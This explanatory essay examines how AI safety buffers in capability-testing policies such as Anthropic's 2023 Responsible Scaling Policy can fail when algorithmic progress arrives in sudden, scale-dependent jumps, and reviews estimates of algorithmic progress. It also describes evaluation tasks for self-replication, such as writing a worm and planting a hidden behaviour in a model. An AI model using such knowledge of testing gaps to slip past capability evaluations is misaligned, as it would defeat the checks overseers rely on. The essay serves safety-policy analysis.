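# Sudden algorithmic breakthroughs and AI safety buffers sized to average progress

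## Capability buffers and the growth rates they assume

Companies that build large AI models periodically run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or attack computer systems without human guidance. Models gain ability between evaluations, so some developers have set the tests to trigger at a level of ability below the one that worries them. The gap between those two levels is a safety buffer. How wide it has to be depends on how fast and how steadily models improve.

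Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives the clearest numbers for such a buffer. Anthropic promised to test its models after every 4x increase in effective compute and aimed for a 6x buffer. It dropped the 6x figure in October 2024 and rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these numbers no longer apply. They are still the best example to work through because the testing interval and the buffer use the same unit, which makes the arithmetic simple.

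### Compute, algorithms and a common unit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

AI models generally become more capable when they are trained with more compute or with better methods, such as a new network design or a better way of adjusting the network's weights during training. Researchers call improvement in methods algorithmic progress, and they usually measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Many of these measurements also include gains from better training data, which are hard to separate out. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained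 a series of newer image-recognition networks until each one matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same years.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods, relative to some fixed reference method. Hernandez and Brown combined a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 with the efficiency gains over those years, and calculated a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Anthropic later used this measure for its testing schedule.

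For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same performance with 4×10^24 FLOP, making it 2.5 times as efficient. The developer uses the new method on a larger run of 4×10^25 FLOP. If the method helps as much at that size, the resulting model performs as well as one trained with the old method on 10^26 FLOP. Effective compute has grown 10x, because raw compute grew 4x and the method multiplied that by 2.5.

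The 2.5 in this example is the method's compute-equivalent gain, or its multiplier. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, a stage known as post-training. They measure a model trained with compute C, both without and with the technique, estimate the compute C′ that a plain model would need to match the improved score, and divide C′ by C. One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore above 20x, and the fine-tuning used roughly 0.1% of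 the original training compute.

However, a multiplier depends on the task and the scale at which it is measured. Davidson and colleagues found a multiplier of about 5x on general science benchmarks and more than 67x on hard mathematics for a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. To account for scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method at compute C. For some innovations f is constant, while for others, called scale-dependent innovations, it changes as C grows, usually upwards. When f rises with C, a laboratory that measures the innovation in a small experiment will underestimate its effect in a large training run.

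Multipliers are easier to work with as logarithms, which add. In base 10, the example above becomes 0.6 for compute plus 0.4 for the method, which makes 1.0, or one order of magnitude. Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line on a log scale, so a buffer can be treated as a distance and the growth rate as a speed. Logarithms also give a fair way to split the credit. If one innovation brings 10x and a string of smaller ones brings another 10x, the total is 100x, and each side supplied half of the gain on the log scale.

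Combining separately measured gains gives only an approximate total, because improvements can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains from a set of changes to language models and got 21.7x, but all the changes together delivered 7.9x. A developer that multiplies published gains to forecast its next model's improvement may well overestimate it.

### Why testing at intervals needs a buffer

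In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is a capability threshold, the point at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to tighten security before training a level-3 model, and to pause training if the security was not in place.

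For self-replication, Anthropic published five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a simple worm that would spread to undefended machines on a small test network. In another, it had to fine-tune an open-source language model to plant a hidden behaviour. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic called this pass mark conservative and chose it to create the buffer, since a model that manages half of these easier precursor tasks one time in ten should still be some way from being able to replicate itself.

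The size of a buffer is hard to know because converting a 50% pass mark into a multiple of effective compute requires forecasting how performance will rise as models grow. Anthropic's 6x figure was always a target, and nobody had measured it. When Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, it conceded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence.

Developers need a buffer against growth mainly because they cannot test continuously. Serious tests take time and often require fine-tuning, and a partly trained model is hard to judge because it has not yet gone through the later training stages that bring out its abilities. Developers also build models in discrete sizes, so the next one may be much larger than the last.

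Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the resulting scheme as a chain. Each test that finds no warning signs justifies a further stretch of scaling, and that justification holds as long as the next test comes before the stretch ends. They list ways the chain can break. The gap between the warning signs and the danger may be narrower than the developer thought, so that the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. The warning signs and the danger may appear together, or a breakthrough may carry a model past both at once. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is generally pessimistic about AI risk, but these mechanisms follow from testing at intervals and don't depend on that pessimism.

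A buffer also has to cover more than growth between tests, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and someone else may later get more out of the same model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark of buffer-overflow bugs, a common kind of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5%. The same model exploited 71% on a single attempt after another team, without retraining it, put it inside better scaffolding, meaning software that structures its work and gives it tools. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating every measured capability as a lower bound, with a buffer to cover later enhancements. Any part of the buffer used for these enhancements is unavailable for growth between tests.

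### The 2023 rule

Anthropic required testing after every 4x rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In practice, according to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company tested a new model once it had reached 4x the compute of the last one tested, and every three months it retested its most capable existing model to see what better fine-tuning had added.

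Anthropic planned a 6x buffer, larger than the 4x interval between evaluations, "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place." If the buffer were also 4x, a model could reach the threshold by the time its test began, and any training during the test would take it over. The extra factor of 1.5 leaves room for that training.

If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and determine whether the model was close to the threshold or the test had been too cautious. A breach occurs when a model crosses the capability threshold before a test has triggered and the safeguards are ready. If this happened during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, consider deleting them, and later revise the rules, for instance by testing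 more often. Anthropic also acknowledged that higher safety levels might require a test every 2x, or a wider buffer to account for the pace of post-training improvements.

Effective compute cannot be measured directly, so the company proposed to estimate it from how model capabilities scaled, using, for example, cross-entropy loss on a test set. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute rises. A developer can draw the curve for its reference method, find the new model's loss on it, and read off how much compute that method would have needed to reach the same loss. If the result is four times the figure for the last model tested, a new test is due, regardless of how much compute the new model actually used.

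But test loss is an average over all sorts of text, while a dangerous ability can be narrow. Anthropic encountered a similar problem in June 2024. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of practical software engineering, while Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's best model, solved 38%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two were only about two points apart. Anthropic judged that the new model had not reached the 4x mark, so the policy did not require the full set of tests. The company ran a range of safety tests anyway, and the model stayed below every threshold of concern.

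This result comes from one model and one internal benchmark, and a rise from 38% to 64% does not correspond to any particular multiple of compute. But it shows that the abilities that matter for safety can change at a different rate from the measure used to schedule testing. A sudden gain in one skill may barely change that measure.

### The arithmetic of smooth growth

Converting 4x and 6x into months requires a growth rate, which the 2023 policy does not give. A footnote in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives one. To explain what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed, Anthropic assumes a baseline in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, for a combined 9x. Anthropic offers these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement.

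With steady growth of g a year, effective compute rises by a factor m in log(m)/log(g) years. At 9x a year:

- a 4x rise takes 7.6 months;
- a 6x rise takes 9.8 months;
- a 1.5x rise takes 2.2 months.

In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm level at one test, and the next test comes after another 4x of growth. The alarm then goes off, but the model has used up 4x of the 6x buffer, leaving 6 divided by 4, or 1.5x. At this growth rate, the developer has a little over two months to finish the tests, interpret them and either stop or get its safeguards ready.

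Most cases leave more slack. If the model was at half the alarm level at the earlier test, it would be at twice the alarm level at the next one, with 3x of slack left. Where the tests fall relative to the alarm level is largely luck, and 3x is also the typical slack if every position is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. At 9x growth a year, that slack lasts six months.

The stated purpose of the quarterly tests was to catch better fine-tuning and tools, while the 4x trigger applied to new models in training. The quarterly tests would help more if they covered new models too. Growth of 9x a year is only 1.7x over three months, which would leave about 3.5x of slack even in the worst case.

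The illustration assumes fairly slow growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing 5x a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress are much shakier. An Epoch AI newsletter post reviews the published estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author's best guess is that better algorithms and data together contribute about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute from the main training run at over 10x a year, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic of a further 3x from post-training. It also puts GPT-4 at 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which was released about four years earlier. That works out to 18x to 32x a year before counting post-training.

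| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Time to 4x | Time to 6x | How long 1.5x of slack lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, illustration: 3x compute, 3x algorithms | 9x | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: 10x main training, 3x post-training | 30x | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| Epoch AI: 5x compute, 10x algorithms and data | 50x | 4.3 months | 5.5 months | 1.2 months |

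The slack is 1.5x in every row. Anthropic counted both the interval and the buffer in effective compute, so faster growth brings the next test and the threshold closer by the same proportion, but it leaves less time to run the tests and act on them. The rule can cope with almost any speed of progress provided that growth is smooth, the developer can see it happening, and effective compute rises by less than 1.5x during the tests. Smoothness matters most, because a developer can stop at the 4x mark only if its models pass through it.

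### The same average in jumps

What happens to this arithmetic if the same average growth arrives in jumps?

Effective compute can still grow 9x over a year if compute grows smoothly at 3x, as before, but the algorithmic 3x arrives as a single discovery each year. In the worst case, a model was again just below the alarm level at its last test. After 7.6 months, smooth growth would have brought effective compute to the 4x mark and triggered a test. Without the year's discovery, effective compute has only doubled, so no test is due. If the discovery arrives the next day, the next model that uses it lands at just over 6x, going from well short of the testing point to beyond the threshold in one step. Unless somebody halts the training run partway to test the model, the alarm never sounds.

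Progress like this is lumpy, meaning that a few large steps account for much of the total gain. A developer could plan for this if every step were exactly 3x. At worst, a step would come just before the 4x mark and bring the total gain to almost 12x, so a 12x buffer would be enough, plus some margin for the time that testing takes.

Planning gets much harder when the sizes of the steps are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large steps are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Wealth, unlike human height, is heavy-tailed. Plenty of people are thousands of times richer than average, but nobody is five times as tall as the average person.

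Two developers could each improve their algorithms about 59,000-fold over ten years, an average of 3x a year, in different ways. The first makes one 3x discovery every year. Its progress comes in jumps, but their sizes aren't heavy-tailed, and after two or three years an observer knows what size to expect. The second makes many small improvements worth a little over 2x a year in total and, once in the decade, a discovery worth 30x. For most of the decade its record looks smoother than the first developer's, and a buffer fitted to that record would look generous. The 30x step would exceed both the 6x and the 12x buffer, even if it came the day after a test, when none of the buffer had been used up. Nothing in the ten years of data would rule out a 100x step in the eleventh.

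## Why a smooth fitted trend does not show that progress is smooth

Most published figures for the pace of algorithmic progress come from fitting an exponential curve to the results of past models. Such a curve usually has a single growth rate, averaged over the whole period. The curve would look just as smooth if most of the gains had come in two or three steps.

### How researchers estimate the average

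The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and record how little compute each newer model needed to reach it, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. The estimate depends heavily on the level. Early models could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, whereas for a hard target they seem to explain almost all of the progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of level and benchmark can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

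Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided fixing a target. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To include algorithmic progress, they multiplied N by e^(at) and D by e^(bt), where t is the publication date in years. A 2020 model then counts as larger and as trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, better algorithms raise effective compute at a rate of a + b, and the compute required for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

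They fitted about 90 variants of this equation and found that the required compute halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. At that rate, the required compute falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with an interval from about 1.5 to 64. A draft from March 2024 had given a much narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

The steady pace in this result is an assumption. Because a and b are constants, the equation cannot represent a sudden gain. If a discovery in 2017 had cut the required compute tenfold overnight, the fitted values of a and b would have been a little higher for every year from 2012 to 2023. Models from just before the discovery would then do somewhat worse than the equation predicts, and models from just after it somewhat better, but both gaps would count as noise in the fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives no reliable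 information about short periods or particular innovations.

Their preferred variant still predicted held-out results well, explaining about 91% of the variation (R² of about 0.91). But it also accounts for model size, training data and the choice of benchmark, so it could score well even if it got the timing of progress wrong. Variants that let the exponents α and β differ or change over time scored between 0.88 and 0.91, so the data barely distinguish between different forms of progress.

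They also tested whether the pace of progress changed by letting the growth rate differ before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but only slightly faster after the other cutoffs they tried, and they called the test statistically under-powered. To estimate the effect of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, they had to add a separate term that lowers the loss of every transformer at once. A smooth trend with a step in it can therefore fit the same data.

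### Two jumps that fit a straight line

A smooth trend can fit the data closely even when progress includes large jumps. Suppose small improvements double a field's efficiency every year, and two discoveries, in years 3 and 8, each multiply it by a further 8. Over ten years, efficiency grows 65,536-fold, an average of 3x a year. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the yearly values gives growth of 3.1x a year, with an R² of 0.98.

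| Year | Efficiency | Fitted line | Efficiency divided by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 81 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 256 | 256 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 512 | 806 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 2,537 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 7,988 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 32,768 | 25,146 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 65,536 | 79,170 | 0.8 |

The last column lists the residuals as ratios. They fall gradually for a few years, rise sharply, and then fall gradually again. This sawtooth pattern shows the jumps, because random errors would scatter without it.

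However, the pattern is this clear only because the series has an exact value for every year. The typical residual is a factor of 1.8. If measurement errors were about that large, a perfectly smooth trend would fit no better than this one, and the errors could easily hide the sawtooth.

The jumps are even harder to see when data are missing. Suppose an observer has only the values for years 1, 4, 6 and 9. The fitted line now gives 3.3x a year, R² rises to 0.99, and no point is off by more than a factor of 1.6, because both jumps fall between the observed years. An observer with only years 3 to 7 is worse off still, because those five points lie exactly on a line of 2x a year, while the increase in the next year is 16x.

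Computer chips are a real example. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. But it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Such jumps are easy to see because chip generations have names, prices and release dates. Algorithmic improvements often have none of these, and developers keep many of them secret.

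### Hidden differences between laboratories

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that treats all models published on the same date as having equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is hard to believe and can bias the estimate of average progress in either direction.

If the laboratories with the best algorithms also collect the most training data, models with more data do better partly because of their algorithms, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to data. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of time divided by the effect of data, so overestimating the effect of data makes progress look too slow. Conversely, a laboratory with much better algorithms may already be ahead and see no need for a huge dataset, in which case the fit makes progress look too fast.

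Whitfill doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger, but one comparison suggests it is the second. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, at around 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at around 0.04. If the experiments are right, the fit overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and the halving time is 6 years (1.1x a year) rather than 8 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

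These hidden differences also make jumps harder to find. If one laboratory makes a discovery and keeps it secret, its models rise above the trend while its competitors' models stay on it. The data would look much the same if that laboratory had had better engineers all along.

### Estimates in 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The estimates he collected for the main training run ranged from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error bars. His own best guess, the 10x a year used earlier, also covers post-training.

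Part of this spread comes from fitting lines to very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around 5x less training compute. A line through those two points implies progress of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. Ho treats this as an obvious outlier, but less extreme versions of the same problem are harder to recognise.

The estimates also measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then estimated how much a model's score rises with extra compute. Using Meta's LLaMA 2 models for that step gave algorithmic progress of 4x a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gave 20x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and included post-training. *Measuring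 the dark energy of AI progress* used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest keeps the model's size and data fixed, so the estimate misses any gain that appears only in larger models.

The latest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), pools four earlier ones. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models, so the estimate is only partly about training.

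| Source | What it covers | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined capability scale | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025, with post-training | 16x–60x; 20x expected for the next year | 2x–200x for the next year |
| Epoch AI | Author's judgement, with post-training | 10x | 2x–50x |
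| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small model, fixed size and data, 2019–2026 | 1.6x | none given |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, half from the cost of running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

None of these figures shows whether gains arrive gradually or suddenly. Even if measured progress is steady, it may come largely from training ever larger models with a few old innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

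The average rate of progress may also be changing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in July that there had been many credible claims of AI speeding up algorithmic progress, but that it was hard to tell by how much.

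### Recognising a change as it happens

A developer might not detect a change of pace in time to widen its buffer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a test of a detection program on simulated data in which the pace of improvement suddenly doubles. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the program detected the change within two to three months. It also reported a speed-up in 38% of simulated series that had none. Under the 2023 rule, the worst-case slack of 1.5x lasts 1.2 to 2.2 months at the growth rates considered earlier, so even a correct warning could come too late. The program is also built to detect a lasting change of pace. After a single jump the old slope returns, so the program could miss the jump or report a speed-up that is already over.

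Even a real jump in capabilities can be hard to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with a striking ability to break into computer systems, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged it too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another analysis, speculates that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP to train Mythos, which would be roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend but could still be high for Anthropic. It reports finding no reliable compute figures for recent models. Without them, outsiders cannot say how much of the jump came from better algorithms.

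### A wrong average and an uneven one

A buffer based on a growth rate can fail because the rate is wrong, or because the rate is right on average but growth is uneven. A confidence interval around the average deals only with the first problem.

A developer might test its models every six months and want a buffer large enough for the algorithmic progress between tests, leaving aside growth in compute. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, that progress would be 3.2x. Because this guess is uncertain, the developer uses the top of his interval, 50x a year, and builds a buffer of 7.1x.

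Now suppose that progress follows the made-up series. The true average is 3x a year, well inside the interval and far below the rate the developer planned for. In eighteen of the twenty half-year periods, efficiency grows by 1.4x and most of the buffer goes unused. In the other two, an 8x discovery on top of the usual 1.4x raises efficiency by 11.3x, which exceeds the whole buffer and causes a breach despite the developer's caution about the average.

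A wide interval gives some accidental protection against jumps. The 7.1x buffer would have absorbed a 4x discovery, but its size reflects how poorly researchers know the average, which need not be related to how large a single discovery can be.

Measuring the average more precisely could even leave a developer less protected. If researchers knew for certain that efficiency grows 3x a year, a developer using the same method would shrink its six-month buffer from 7.1x to 1.7x, but the gain in the two bad periods would still be 11.3x. To plan for such periods, the developer would need to know how large individual steps can be and how often they occur. Ho and colleagues recommend measuring these gains through experiments on specific innovations, because their own method cannot isolate each innovation's contribution.

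## The largest algorithmic gains in language models

Researchers can measure the effect of a single innovation by training one model with it and another without it. For language models, such experiments and some rougher comparisons point to a few large gains. The largest came from the transformer, which began to replace an older network design, the LSTM, in 2017. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training text, brought a smaller gain. The others came from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, and from training models to reason at length before they answer.

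Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the whole gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by estimating its parts separately. In the revised version of their paper, the parts multiply to 3,360x: 352x from the transformer, 3.7x from Chinchilla scaling, and about 2.6x from everything else. On a log scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone 72%.

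If these figures are right, one invention accounted for most of a decade's progress. But the 352x figure is extrapolated from very small models, and other researchers credit much of the progress to steadily improving training data.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It updates an internal memory after each token and predicts the next one from that memory alone. The transformer instead uses self-attention, which compares each token directly with the tokens before it, so it can link distant words without carrying the connection through every step in between. It can also process a whole passage at once during training, which suits modern chips. This parallel processing saves time but not arithmetic, so it doesn't count towards a multiplier measured in FLOP.

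Estimates of the transformer's multiplier differ widely, partly because they use different baselines. Hernandez and Brown found that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, to reach the same quality on an English-to-French translation benchmark. Researchers made other improvements in the three years between those two systems. Compared with GNMT, which came only a year before the transformer, the gain was 9x.

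*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the transformer's efficiency gain at 20x to 50x, based on the training compute figures in the original transformer paper. The smaller of that paper's two transformers took 3.3×10^18 FLOP, while a competitor with no better results took 7.7×10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger transformer took 2.3×10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a competitor that took 1.2×10^21, or 52 times as much. The second competitor was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models working together, so part of that gap comes from training several models.

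Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from transformers statistically, by adding a transformer term to their trend equation. The term lowers the reducible loss, the part of the loss that better training can remove, by 5.4%. This is equivalent to using 9.6x as much compute, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 34.5x. In their March 2024 draft, the estimate was 7.2x.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60x to the same paper. That number almost certainly comes from a passage where Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's 61x translation result as an example. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 9.6x in the published version, and it is the typical advantage over the 127 other models in their data, not the advantage over one system from 2014.

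### An advantage that grows with compute

The statistical estimate barely changes with scale. It is 8.4x at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6x at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They used the same web text throughout and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

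L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

As before, L is the loss and C the training compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could get below on this text. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss above that floor, called the reducible loss. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

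Because the slopes differ, the multiplier depends on the target loss. A transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. At a loss of 4.4, an LSTM needs 29 times as much compute as a transformer. Setting the two curves equal shows that the multiplier grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so every tenfold increase in compute raises the transformer's advantage about 2.4-fold.

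When the curves are extended to the compute of notable models in 2017, the multiplier is about 77x. At the paper's 2023 figure for a notable model, 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the multiplier is 352x for a transformer that still divides compute the older way.

| Source | Comparison | Multiplier of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, against a system from one year earlier | 9x |
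| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, against a system from three years earlier | 61x |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation, from published training costs | 20x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to 230 language models | 9.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models, loss of 5.3 | 7.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models, loss of 4.4 | 29x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77x |
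| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352x |

The comparison with the previous year's system may matter most for a safety buffer, because a developer that adopts a new design is replacing the best method it already had, not a plain LSTM. On translation, the gain over the previous year's system was 9x.

### Dividing compute between the model and its text

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Researchers later traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, a parameter count that left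 out part of the network, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla law was correct, worked out the loss that a model sized by Kaplan's rule would reach, and compared the compute needed to reach that loss under each rule. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, and about 7x at 10^23 FLOP. Ho and colleagues had made a similar calculation in their draft and found a gain of 2x to 4x for the largest models of the time.

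Only developers who had followed Kaplan's rule gained from the correction, and for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developer used. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

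### Small refinements and mixture-of-experts

Apart from these two changes, Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains. They took a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with modern components, swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older or simpler alternative | Multiplier |
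|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's updates | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |

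These gains overlap too. Multiplying the separate results for everything except the optimizer gives a modern transformer a predicted efficiency 3.55 times that of a 2017-style one, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T.

These refinements also do not grow much with scale. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093.

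Mixture-of-experts is harder to classify. In this design, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can hold far more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it but took a constant 2x gain from earlier studies. That 2x is most of the 2.6x they assign to everything other than the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

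That figure may be too low. Sanderson and colleagues estimate about 7x, because an early mixture-of-experts model called the Switch Transformer trained about seven times faster than an ordinary model with the same compute per token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two scaling studies, one that puts the gain at 7x for 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20x for 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size, since the higher estimate is for the smaller run.

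The trend fitted by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000x, which is 6.5 times more than Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Replacing their 2x for mixture-of-experts with 7x would raise their total to nearly 12,000x and close most of that gap. Mixture-of-experts would then be a third large innovation that had been counted among the small refinements.

### How one switch can look like steady invention

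Scale dependence could explain smooth measured progress even without a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer in 2017, divides its compute well, and then changes only the size of its training runs, which grow 4.1x a year. On the extrapolated curves, its 2017 model has a multiplier of about 77x over an LSTM, and its 2023 model has one of about 1,300x. An analyst comparing both models with an LSTM would conclude that algorithms had improved 17-fold in six years, or 1.6x a year, although the laboratory had invented nothing in that time.

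Measured growth in efficiency depends on which method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at an assumed 2x.

The field adopted the transformer while training runs were still small, so part of the gain arrived gradually as compute grew over the following years. A developer that discovers a scale-dependent method when its runs are already large gets the whole gain at once. For example, a laboratory that switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2023 would have gained the full 1,300x in one step. Forethought similarly argues that a method that gives a 3x gain today might give 100x if somebody discovers it later, at a much larger scale.

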